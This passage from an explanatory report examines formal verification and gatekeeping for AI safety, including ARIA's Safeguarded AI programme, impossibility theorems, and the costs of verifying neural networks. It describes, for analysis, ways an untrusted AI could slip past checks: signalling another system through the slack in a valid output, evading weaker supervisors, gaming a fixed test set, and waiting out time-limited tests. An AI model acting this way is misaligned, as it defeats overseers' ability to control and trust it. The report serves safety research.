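Dalrymple and colleagues would train such a system by having one model translate theorems from ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language while another tried to prove them. A translation would need a proof and would also have to help in proving other results, as the original theorem does, because a mistranslated theorem may be true too. These models would learn only mathematics and computer science and could act only by adding proven statements to a library, so they would have little opportunity to seek power.

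Controllers for physical equipment are harder to verify, because a neural network that controls a power grid has too many possible states to examine. Ammann's programme is looking at certificates, which are mathematical objects whose existence implies that a system has some property. Suppose a heating controller halves the difference x between a room's temperature and its target at every step, and let

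V(x) = x².

V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the temperature must approach the target from any starting point. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. Writing one by hand for a power grid with a neural controller would be impractical, but a neural network could learn a candidate, and a small trusted program could check it with far less work than finding it would take.

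### ARIA's change of direction

Ammann's programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million and belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency. When it began in 2024 under Dalrymple, it aimed to show that AI could do valuable work behind a gatekeeper, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be available only in this way. Under the original plan, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, some teams would develop mathematical tools, a non-profit organisation would receive £18 million for machine learning, and others would apply the results to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine teams had funding for applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

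In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had cancelled the machine-learning part. General AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop. He told ARIA he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus, though it allowed existing projects to run to their scheduled end. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that have to go through it, and ARIA says rapid progress disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

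Dalrymple had become more pessimistic about guarantees too. In January 2026 he told *The Guardian* that the science needed to make AI systems reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, and he recommended technical work to control and limit the harm (Storyboard18, *World running out of time for AI safety*, 2026). By May he had become an adviser to the programme and Ammann had taken over as director. According to the notes to his Cognitive Revolution interview, he expects both rogue and well-behaved AI systems, and now wants the tools to help the well-behaved ones prove things to each other and form a defensive coalition.

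ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals also had a track for teams that would attack the results. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes work in eight-week sprints, which lets teams revise their ambitions as AI improves. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is funding the work to find out how far AI can extend the methods of HACMS, so the funding suggests that the approach is promising but doesn't yet show that it works.

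ARIA stopped its largest planned trial of gatekeepers before it could produce a result, so the change of direction does not show that gatekeepers fail. ARIA stopped partly because general models were catching up with what it had planned to build, and partly because it no longer expected enough developers to use a gatekeeper. Cybersecurity is also a much easier test of the framework than the physical applications would have been, because it places fewer demands on the world model.

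### Crude models and vague harms

Andrew Dickson challenged this part of the framework in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about the symbols in a model, and he argued that people can't model or measure the systems behind the most serious AI threats well enough for such a proof to hold in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

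Supporters reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. The grid engineers only needed demand in the second hour to stay between 52 and 60 MW, and didn't predict an exact figure. People are harder to predict than electricity demand, but Dalrymple and colleagues would let the model include a set of things a person might do and require the proof to hold for all of them. A proof about a pump could cover the nurse pressing any buttons in any order.

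This works well for the pump but badly for a chatbot. If the model allows a patient to react to a sentence in any way, every sentence could lead to harm, and the gatekeeper has to reject them all. If it allows only sensible reactions, someone has to define them and show that real patients stay within them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world where such plans succeed must be predictable enough to model. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the gatekeeper might let through. People might also be unable to read the AI's own model. The argument therefore shows that useful predictions are possible, but not that people could build an audited model with a sound guarantee.

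Their best reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts them in writing, where regulators and outside experts can dispute them. A reassuring set of test results doesn't offer that advantage. But writing the assumptions down doesn't make them any truer, and an alert human supervisor may notice a danger that nobody thought to put in the model.

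Specifications raise similar problems. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. They could also substitute something measurable, but a system that tried to reduce the number of alarms in a hospital, for example, might make the alarms less sensitive.

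Part of the answer is to specify how a whole system should behave when nobody can specify its parts. Engineers can't formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian, but they can require that the car doesn't hit one. AI could also help people write specifications by producing cases on which two drafts disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches also need a formal target, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This reply is less convincing to supporters of debate, who rely on human judges to assess qualities that nobody can write down.

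As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit. Her programme therefore funds tools that help people follow research that moves far faster than they are used to, and she lists scalable oversight among its goals. With a gatekeeper, supervisors are still needed, but they judge a specification instead of each output. They can examine the specification slowly and reuse it for thousands of outputs, but any mistake they miss affects all of those outputs.

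The proof must also apply to the machine in use. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. A hospital that receives a proof from a supplier also needs to know that the proof covers the software in its own pumps.

### Which outputs people can still check

The eight applications that Dalrymple and colleagues describe differ greatly in how easily they can be checked. For code translation, the specification and the world model are close to what engineers already write. For an AI that diagnoses diseases, the specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body. This specification describes what a good doctor does, but not in a form that a proof checker could use.

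Some open-ended questions can be checked if people accept a narrower answer. Nobody can prove in general whether a DNA sequence is dangerous, but a biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and a gatekeeper on a DNA synthesiser would only have to check each order against the list. Researchers would have to apply to the board before making a sequence that isn't on it. Chips that work only in certain places are another realistic early target.

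Even a correct output can contain more than people asked for. In the power example, the battery could supply 11 MW and then 6 MW instead of 12 and 5, and the plan would still meet the specification. An untrusted AI could use that choice to send a signal to another system, or to favour an outcome the engineers hadn't considered. Dalrymple proposes adding tiebreakers until only one answer is valid. If the plan must also use as little of the battery as possible, the only valid plan has the battery supply exactly 0, 10 and 4 MW.

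According to the notes to his interview, tasks of this kind could eventually account for an estimated 5 to 12% of GDP. Even at the upper end, most economic activity would need some other form of assurance. Advice to a patient deciding whether a painful treatment is worth another six months of life has no single best answer, unlike a power schedule, which can have one once engineers have agreed on what to minimise.

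## What the impossibility theorems do and do not rule out

Proof checkers and debating AI systems work very differently, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that mathematics prevents either from certifying a general AI system as safe. He makes three claims:

- No verifier can be sound (it never certifies an unsafe system), complete (it certifies every safe one) and fast.
- Even if a verifier certifies a system today, no algorithm can tell in advance whether the system will still be safe after it modifies itself.
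- A system can evade any supervisor weaker than itself, and nobody can certify a supervisor strong enough to prevent this.

He concludes that only narrow AI can have a permanent certificate of safety. The classical theorems he starts from are correct, but several of the steps from them to this conclusion fail.

### Sound, complete and fast

A verifier can easily have two of the three properties. One that rejects everything is sound and fast, one that accepts everything is complete and fast, and one that tries every case of a finite system is sound and complete. Gatekeepers give up completeness, but a hospital that turns away good pump software for lack of a proof can ask for another version.

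For systems with unlimited inputs, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Under Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic and has axioms a program can list leaves some true statements unprovable. Some AI systems may therefore be safe although nobody can prove it, but this doesn't show that any system people want to build is one of them. Neither theorem rules out the two-step proof that a pump never delivers more than 10 ml in a session, even though that proof covers request sequences of every length.

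Melo and colleagues propose using only finite machines that halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that safety is undecidable across all possible finite hardware. He infers this from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure.

A hospital doesn't need a guarantee that covers all possible hardware. It has specific pumps with a specific amount of memory, and even a manufacturer with a thousand models has a finite list. Gumbau Mezquita says the universal guarantee is necessary because a system that modifies itself might end up in any configuration, but developers could restrict which configurations it may move to.

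He also argues that checking a single finite machine can be too slow. For some specifications, the problem is at least as hard as anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that ideal debate can decide. He claims that, if P and PSPACE are different, no sub-exponential method can verify these specifications. But that assumption only excludes polynomial-time methods. A method that took 2^√n steps would be sub-exponential but not polynomial, and for n = 400 it would need about a million steps, compared with about 10^120 for one that took 2^n.

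This mistake can probably be repaired, because many computer scientists believe a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, that would also rule out such methods. A bigger weakness is that the result concerns the hardest specifications, and "never more than 10 ml" is not one of them. Gumbau Mezquita asserts, but doesn't prove, that a self-improving AI needs a specification language powerful enough to express the hardest ones.

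### When a system rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a function Φ that turns a program x into its next version, Φ(x). He proves that for certain kinds of Φ, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property of x.

From this he infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will remain safe. His own example shows that this inference is invalid. He calls a program safe if it answers every input, and the modification makes it answer only the input 0 and run forever on all others. This change makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "it will become unsafe" is right about all of them. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program was safe to begin with.

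The conclusion does hold for some other modifications. Suppose that before answering input y, the new version runs the old one on every input from 0 to y and freezes if any answer is 0. A safe program then stays safe only if it never answers 0, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever answers 0.

But people can choose which modifications to allow. An AI system could rewrite the code that produces the pump's requests every night for years, and the session limit would still hold as long as the system couldn't change the line that caps each dose. This contradicts the claim that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem no longer applies if developers restrict the modifications, although he says the system then loses some of its capacity to improve.

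Developers could also check each new version before it runs, leaving the old one running until the check is finished. This avoids the problem Gumbau Mezquita raises, that a new version may act without a certificate while it is being checked. But developers may give up a lot by waiting if a system can rewrite itself in an hour and the check takes a week.

### The endless chain of supervisors

Suppose a supervisor always tests drug-pump software on the same 1,000 prescriptions. A program could store the correct doses for those prescriptions in a table and give an overdose for every other prescription, and the supervisor would approve it. Gumbau Mezquita proves that such a program exists for every verifier that checks only behaviour on a finite set of inputs, if that set is known in advance and the verifier approves whenever it finds no errors.

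This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but he extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, because none can inspect infinitely many inputs. He overlooks verifiers that read the code. The table of prescriptions would be easy to see in an ordinary program, and interval bounds can cover infinitely many inputs. Reading the code helps less with a large neural network, where the same trick could be spread over billions of weights.

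He then considers stronger supervisors. He argues that a supervisor that can judge everything a general AI does must be as expressive as that AI, and so must be a general AI itself. It therefore needs its own supervisor, which needs another, without end. In his view, this argument applies to debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling.

But his theorem applies only if every supervisor in the chain modifies itself in a way that can make it unsafe, and developers can save a supervisor's weights and never change them. A checker also doesn't have to be as expressive as the system whose work it checks. The 300-line checker for Metamath always halts, so it isn't Turing-complete, but it can check proofs about programs that are.

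If the work comes with a formal proof, the chain of supervisors can end with a proof-checking program short enough for people to read. When the chain ends with a human judge instead, as in debate, nobody has a proof that she is right. An AI supervisor with frozen weights keeps whatever faults it had when they were frozen. It is still reasonable to ask who supervises the supervisors, but the answer depends on how reliable particular judges are, which this theorem doesn't address.

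### How a weak verifier can question a strong prover

A verifier can sometimes check a claim that it could never have worked out alone. Imagine a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, he can always tell. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

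In an interactive proof, a verifier checks a claim by questioning a prover it doesn't have to trust. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by asking random questions of a single prover with unlimited computing power, and that the chance of error can be made as small as desired. So the PSPACE-hard checks that Gumbau Mezquita considers out of reach may be out of reach only for a verifier working alone.

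Interactive proofs also have limits. The prover may need an enormous amount of computation, the question must have a precise mathematical form, and each proof covers only one answer. A hospital could confirm that today's dosing schedule meets a formal requirement without learning anything about tomorrow's. That might be enough for a supervisor who checks every schedule before use.

### A safe program that no one can certify yet

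*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a situation much closer to real gatekeeping. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and run it with no time limit, but it must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. One operation, "opening the safe", is forbidden.

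A program could go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but they haven't proved the conjecture. If it is true, the program is safe, and a certificate that the program is safe would prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps and, as expected, the safe stayed shut.

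If a program opens the safe, anyone can confirm the violation by running it up to that step. But no one can establish that a program will never open the safe by watching it for a finite time. A proof can establish this for some programs, but Pérez-Acle shows that no system of checkable evidence can do so for every program that never opens the safe.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
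| --- | --- | --- |
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No, because a report that seems to be missing something may only be late | No, because two reports that match so far may differ later |
| Answer every request eventually | No, because an answer may still come | No, because the next request may go unanswered |

We can confirm that a program obeys a rule about its visible behaviour only if a finite record can show that the rule has been met and can't later be broken. Pérez-Acle therefore recommends requirements such as "publish a signed statement before acting", which stay met once a program has met them. This advice is sensible where it applies, but an overdose limit has to be a "never" rule, which no finite record can confirm.

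He also shows how to write a safe program that a given gatekeeper can't certify. The program searches for evidence that the gatekeeper would accept as proof that the program is safe, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound gatekeeper can never accept such evidence, so the program searches forever without opening the safe. Rejecting this program loses nothing useful, but each gatekeeper misses infinitely many safe programs, and the theorem doesn't determine how many of them people would want.

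### What a time limit costs

If each program may run for at most T steps, a gatekeeper can run the program for T steps in a sealed environment and see whether it opens the safe. Getting the answer sooner by reading the code would be more convenient.

A gatekeeper can't always be right about what a program will do within a step limit while using far fewer steps than that limit. Someone can write a short program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the gatekeeper returns "safe" with enough steps to spare, the program opens the safe, and if it returns "unsafe", the program does nothing. A gatekeeper that never makes a mistake must therefore use nearly the whole limit on this program. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs for eight gatekeepers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran its program for the full limit judged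 it correctly every time.

This also shows why finite memory helps so little in the worst case. On a machine with m bits of memory, running a program for 2^m steps shows whether it will ever open the safe, but a checker that is always right may also need on the order of 2^m steps. For 100 bits, that is about 10^30 steps.

A gatekeeper can be faster if it is allowed to refuse programs it can't judge. Let P be the set of programs that it may admit and O the set that it must admit. It then needs a checkable list A such that

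O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The list A must contain every program in O and none outside P, and it may include any of the other safe programs. If O is the set of pump programs that come with a valid proof, A can equal O, because a proof checker can recognise its members. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier similarly admits only extension programs that it can prove safe. But if O contains every safe program, no such list exists.

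### Tests on 2.2 million random programs

To see how often these problems arise in ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. He tested them by running each for a fixed number of steps and permitting any that hadn't yet opened the safe.

Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures exclude programs that Pérez-Acle couldn't establish as safe or unsafe.

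Longer tests didn't remove the errors for the rule about secrets. At 64 steps or more, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. Every error at 1,024 and 4,096 steps came from a program that published the same endless sequence whichever secret it held, but at a speed that depended on the secret, so one report was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

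The results suggest that a short test would catch most accidental violations in programs like these. But random instructions are a poor model of code from a capable AI system, and a system trying to open the safe could wait until the test was over. Gatekeepers that require a proof don't have this weakness, because the proof must rule out violations at any time.

### The cost of verifying a neural network

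Most neural networks always halt, but they can still be very hard to verify. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves a hardness result for ReLU networks, whose hidden units apply max(0, …). Deciding whether any permitted input to such a network can produce a given kind of output is NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the player has to satisfy a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". For this condition, the network calculates

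y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

For each of the n conditions, the network computes 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, then adds up the results. The total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. If a total of n is the forbidden output, anyone who can verify the network can also tell whether the puzzle has a solution, and no one knows a fast way to do that for all such puzzles.

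Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified useful networks, working on 45 from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which either pass their value on or output 0, so checking every combination could mean 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Their program considers a unit's two options separately only when it has to, and it could ignore many units altogether. They proved several properties, for instance that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

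These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and their input, a handful of numbers describing two aircraft, is much simpler than text. Language models are transformers, a design in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can decide if any input makes a transformer give a certain output. No algorithm can decide this for idealised transformers with exact arithmetic. If every number has a fixed number of bits, as on a real computer, the question is decidable but can take exponential time or worse. With a limit on the length of the input, it can still be NP-complete.

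*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with N can count to 2^(2^N), which is about 10^77 for N = 8. Such a transformer could behave well on every input shorter than that and then fail. Under standard assumptions, an algorithm that always detects such failures needs doubly exponential time. However, the proof uses a simplified model of how transformers combine information, and no real system will ever read 10^77 tokens. The result for inputs of limited length, which is also discouraging, is more relevant to developers.

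Converting a transformer into something simpler to analyse can also be impractical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows how to approximate one with a weighted automaton, a machine that moves between states and assigns a number to each text. The method needs tables whose size grows as |Σ|^(2θ), where |Σ| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and θ sets where the approximation is cut off. With 100,000 tokens and θ = 3, that is about 10^30.

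Researchers have had more success with small programs that imitate transformers. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, worked with C-RASP, a simple language for the kinds of counting that transformers can learn. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets are balanced by counting the opening and closing brackets and confirming that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals match at the end.

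No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts any input. Jiang and colleagues still built a tool that generates programs from examples and verifies them, taking at most 300 seconds for each of their benchmarks. The tool translates the programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has good verification software. The problem is therefore undecidable in general but manageable for the examples people chose. However, the tool verifies the short program and not a trained transformer. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), only a few works have dealt with verifying transformers.

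### Limited capability or unverifiable risk

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that results of this kind leave developers with three options. They can limit AI systems to what people can verify, accept a risk that nobody can verify, or invent a safety method that doesn't depend on verifying behaviour. Yao says that as AI becomes more capable, its mistakes can do more damage, so society demands a lower error rate just as verification becomes harder.

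Yao's main theorem is about systems flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on m inputs. He claims that verifying an error rate below roughly 2^(−m) is coNP-complete, the same kind of difficulty as proving that one of the logic puzzles above has no solution. He adds that practical safety standards, such as one failure in a billion, fall in this intractable range for any sufficiently complex system.

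That last step is backwards. As m grows, 2^(−m) shrinks, so the error rates covered by the theorem fall further below one in a billion. At m = 100 they are about 10^(−30). Testers can establish a rate below one in a billion, with 95% confidence, by running about three billion random cases without a failure, however complex the system is. This is expensive, and the cases have to resemble real use, but it is tractable.

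Yao answers a related objection by arguing that average cases matter less for advanced AI, because a capable system with bad goals would look for rare failures. This is a good reason to want a proof that covers every input. But it also means that the error rate on random inputs, which his theorem is about, is the wrong measure of safety.

Yao also claims that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, which means that picking weights at random would have no chance of producing one. Consider a small network with h = max(0, 2x − 1) and y = 3h + 1, where y is a pump's rate and x lies between 0 and 1. If the numbers 2, −1, 3 and 1 each change by up to 0.1, the rate still can't exceed 3.1 × 1.2 + 1.1 = 4.82 ml an hour, well below the limit of 10. A whole range of weights is therefore safe. Yao's experiment also conflicts with the claim, because 0.372% of his 50,000 random policies met the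 safety threshold. Safe policies were rare in that sample, but developers train networks instead of picking their weights at random.

The three options still fairly describe the choice facing anyone who wants to certify a large network as a whole. But they leave out checking each output separately, as the gatekeeper did with the battery plan for the power line.

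## How much ability a verifiable system gives up

The first of Yao's three options, restricting AI systems to what people can verify, is attractive only if the restricted systems are still good enough to use. Researchers have measured how much ability image classifiers and small language models lose under such restrictions. In some cases the restricted system loses no ability, and in others it loses almost half its accuracy.

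### Networks that tools can verify as they are

Katz and colleagues verified existing aircraft collision-avoidance networks in 2017 without changing them, so the networks lost no performance. Each network has about 13,000 parameters (learned numbers) and five inputs. Some of the original proofs took days, and some attempts never finished. An annual competition for verification tools now uses the networks as a standard test, with a limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about them.

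Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round, held in July 2026, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each question consists of a network, a range of inputs and a property. A tool has to prove that the property holds for the whole range, or find an input that breaks it, within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

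That success rate is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because participants propose the questions and vote on which ones to include. The networks are also small by current standards. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and was also the largest a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). For this network, the tools had six hours to answer 18 questions about whether changes to a picture, from a single pixel to all of them, could alter its label. The competition's two dedicated vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because their designers removed most of the usual layers to make verification feasible.

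The difficulty of verifying a network depends only partly on its size. Some networks in the competition have up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and a design that researchers have found ways to verify quickly. Splitting the input range into pieces is practical with two inputs, but a small colour picture has 3,072, and splitting the range of each one in two gives 2^3072 combinations, or about 10^925.

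Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, which its author blamed on a last-minute bug. The runner-up, vibecheck, gave none, although two researchers had built it in two months by having the AI system Claude write the code. People have little reason to trust such a program's answers without a way to check them, and Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that another program can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, so a proof may fail in borderline cases.

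### Pictures that keep their label

An attacker can often make an ordinary image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its colours too slightly for a person to notice. Certified training tries to prevent this by favouring networks with tight interval bounds, so that a verifier can prove small changes won't alter the label.

Researchers often test this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Standard accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove that no permitted change alters the label. A permitted change may move every colour value in a picture, each between 0 and 255, by up to a set number of steps.

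| Permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 steps | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2 steps | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8 steps | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8 steps | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

These results are the state of the art for certified training, according to Ladner and colleagues, but they are far below those of ordinary networks, which have labelled more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly for years. With changes of up to two steps, the network loses more than ten percentage points of accuracy, and the developer has no proof for another 17.5% of the pictures. With eight steps, a change of about 3% in each value, the network mislabels more than four pictures in ten even when nobody attacks it.

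Some of this shortfall comes from the verifier. At two steps, the wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier also ran out of time on more pictures for that network. If every undecided case were safe, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. Across six networks, two of them trained on a harder set of pictures, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided. Those cases alone took about 35 days of computing time.

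The proof also shows only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy can count correct labels because people have already labelled the test pictures, but nobody has labelled the new pictures. If a network mistakes a tumour on an X-ray for a shadow, a verifier might prove that it would make the same mistake on every nearly identical X-ray. Tilting the X-ray by a few degrees could also change its pixels by far more than eight steps, and the proof doesn't cover changes that large.

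### Transformers that can't overreact

The same idea can apply to a whole model instead of the surroundings of one picture. A function f has a Lipschitz bound K if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K × ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The double bars measure the size of a difference. If a pump program has a bound of 2 and a patient's recorded weight changes by 1 kg, the rate can't change by more than 2 ml an hour.

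Ordinary transformers have no such bound, because attention, the step that combines information from different positions, can be arbitrarily sensitive. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) replaced attention with a version whose sensitivity they could limit. A layer also normally adds its result to its input, which can double the sensitivity, so 12 layers could multiply it by 2^12 = 4,096. The researchers had each layer take a weighted average of the two instead. After every training step, they also shrank any weights that exceeded a set limit.

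On a small scale this cost nothing. A transformer trained on Shakespeare's works had a bound below 2 and a lower prediction error than the usual baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. On internet text, with 145 million parameters, the results were much worse:

| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy at predicting the next token |
| --- | --- |
| None | 39.4% |
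| 10^264 | 39.5% |
| 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 10 | 21.2% |

The model that matched the unrestricted one also needed four times as much training text, and its bound is useless in practice because it allows the output to change by up to 10^264 times as much as the input.

The true sensitivity is probably far lower. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted model. Newhouse and colleagues calculate the bound by combining the worst case for each layer, but a single input may never produce the worst case in every layer at once. A better way of calculating bounds might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy without making the model more sensitive, but it would have to tighten the bound by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

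### Easier to read, but not proved safe

A developer might accept less than a proof if people could understand how a model works. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each artificial neuron had few connections to trace.

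The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed every part of the model that it didn't need, leaving what is called a circuit. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention step then carries the type of quotation mark to the end of the string.

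Making a model sparser, by forcing more of its weights to zero, worsens its predictions if the total number of weights stays the same. A bigger model can make up for this, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call the sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and doubt that such models will ever match the leading systems.

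Gao and colleagues used another of the circuits to predict when the model would make a mistake. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and closes both lists if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both lists. The same two brackets in 20 tokens give only 0.1, so it closes just one. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause this error, and found that they did, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

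Finding a fault is useful, but it doesn't rule out others. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation covers only the nine that matter for that task. Some of the circuits' neurons also respond to different things in other text. Explaining each of three circuits took a researcher roughly a day. At that rate, one person would need about 40 years to explain a model with 10,000 equally simple behaviours.

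*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. This could make the models faster to interpret, but an explanation that fits the evidence doesn't guarantee how a model will behave on every input.

Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results for a way to avoid the loss of ability. They train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activity. Developers could then use the ordinary model and study the sparse one to understand how the ordinary one works. The explanation would be only as good as the translation, which might be accurate on typical text but fail on rare, important inputs.

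### Cutting a narrow system out of a general one

*The Singapore Consensus* suggests that developers could also restrict an AI system by leaving out autonomy, breadth or great competence, since it describes systems that combine all three as the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely competent but neither broad nor autonomous. Its users lose little, since they only want those predictions.

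Building more systems like AlphaFold may be difficult. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, identifies two obstacles. One is that a network sometimes has to train on broad data to learn a narrow skill. In experiments on an artificial task, this happened when the skill depended on simpler ones, which the network learned first from the broad data. A system that calculates drug doses might similarly have to learn arithmetic and unit conversion first.

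The other obstacle is that developers often can't find a separate part of a large network that holds the skill they want to keep. If the neurons that calculate doses also help to write persuasive letters, removing the letter-writing skill may damage the dose calculations. The three researchers tried adding a term to the training objective to gather the wanted skills into parts of the network that survive pruning, while the network unlearns the rest.

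Developers may therefore have to build a broad system, with all its risks, before they can make a narrow one. The narrow system would have fewer ways to cause harm, but failing to find a dangerous skill in it doesn't prove the skill is gone.

### The measurements together

| System | Property | Size | Performance with the restriction | Performance without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft networks | Advice follows stated rules across whole ranges of inputs | 13,000 parameters each | No loss, as engineers test the original networks | The same |
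| VGGNet16 | Label survives changes to chosen pixels | 138 million parameters | No loss, but a tool may find no proof | The same |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Label survives small changes to every pixel | Seven-layer network | 83.5%, or 66.0% with a proof | Over 95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Label survives larger changes | Seven-layer network | 57.2%, or 35.5% with a proof | Over 95% |
| Transformer with a bound of 10 | Limited sensitivity to any change in input | 145 million parameters | 21.2% | 39.4% |
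| Sparse transformers | Nothing proved, but circuits are 16 times smaller | Readable up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Much more computation for the same ability | Ordinary efficiency |
| Narrow systems | Nothing proved, but fewer skills | Varies | Some wanted skills may suffer | All skills kept |
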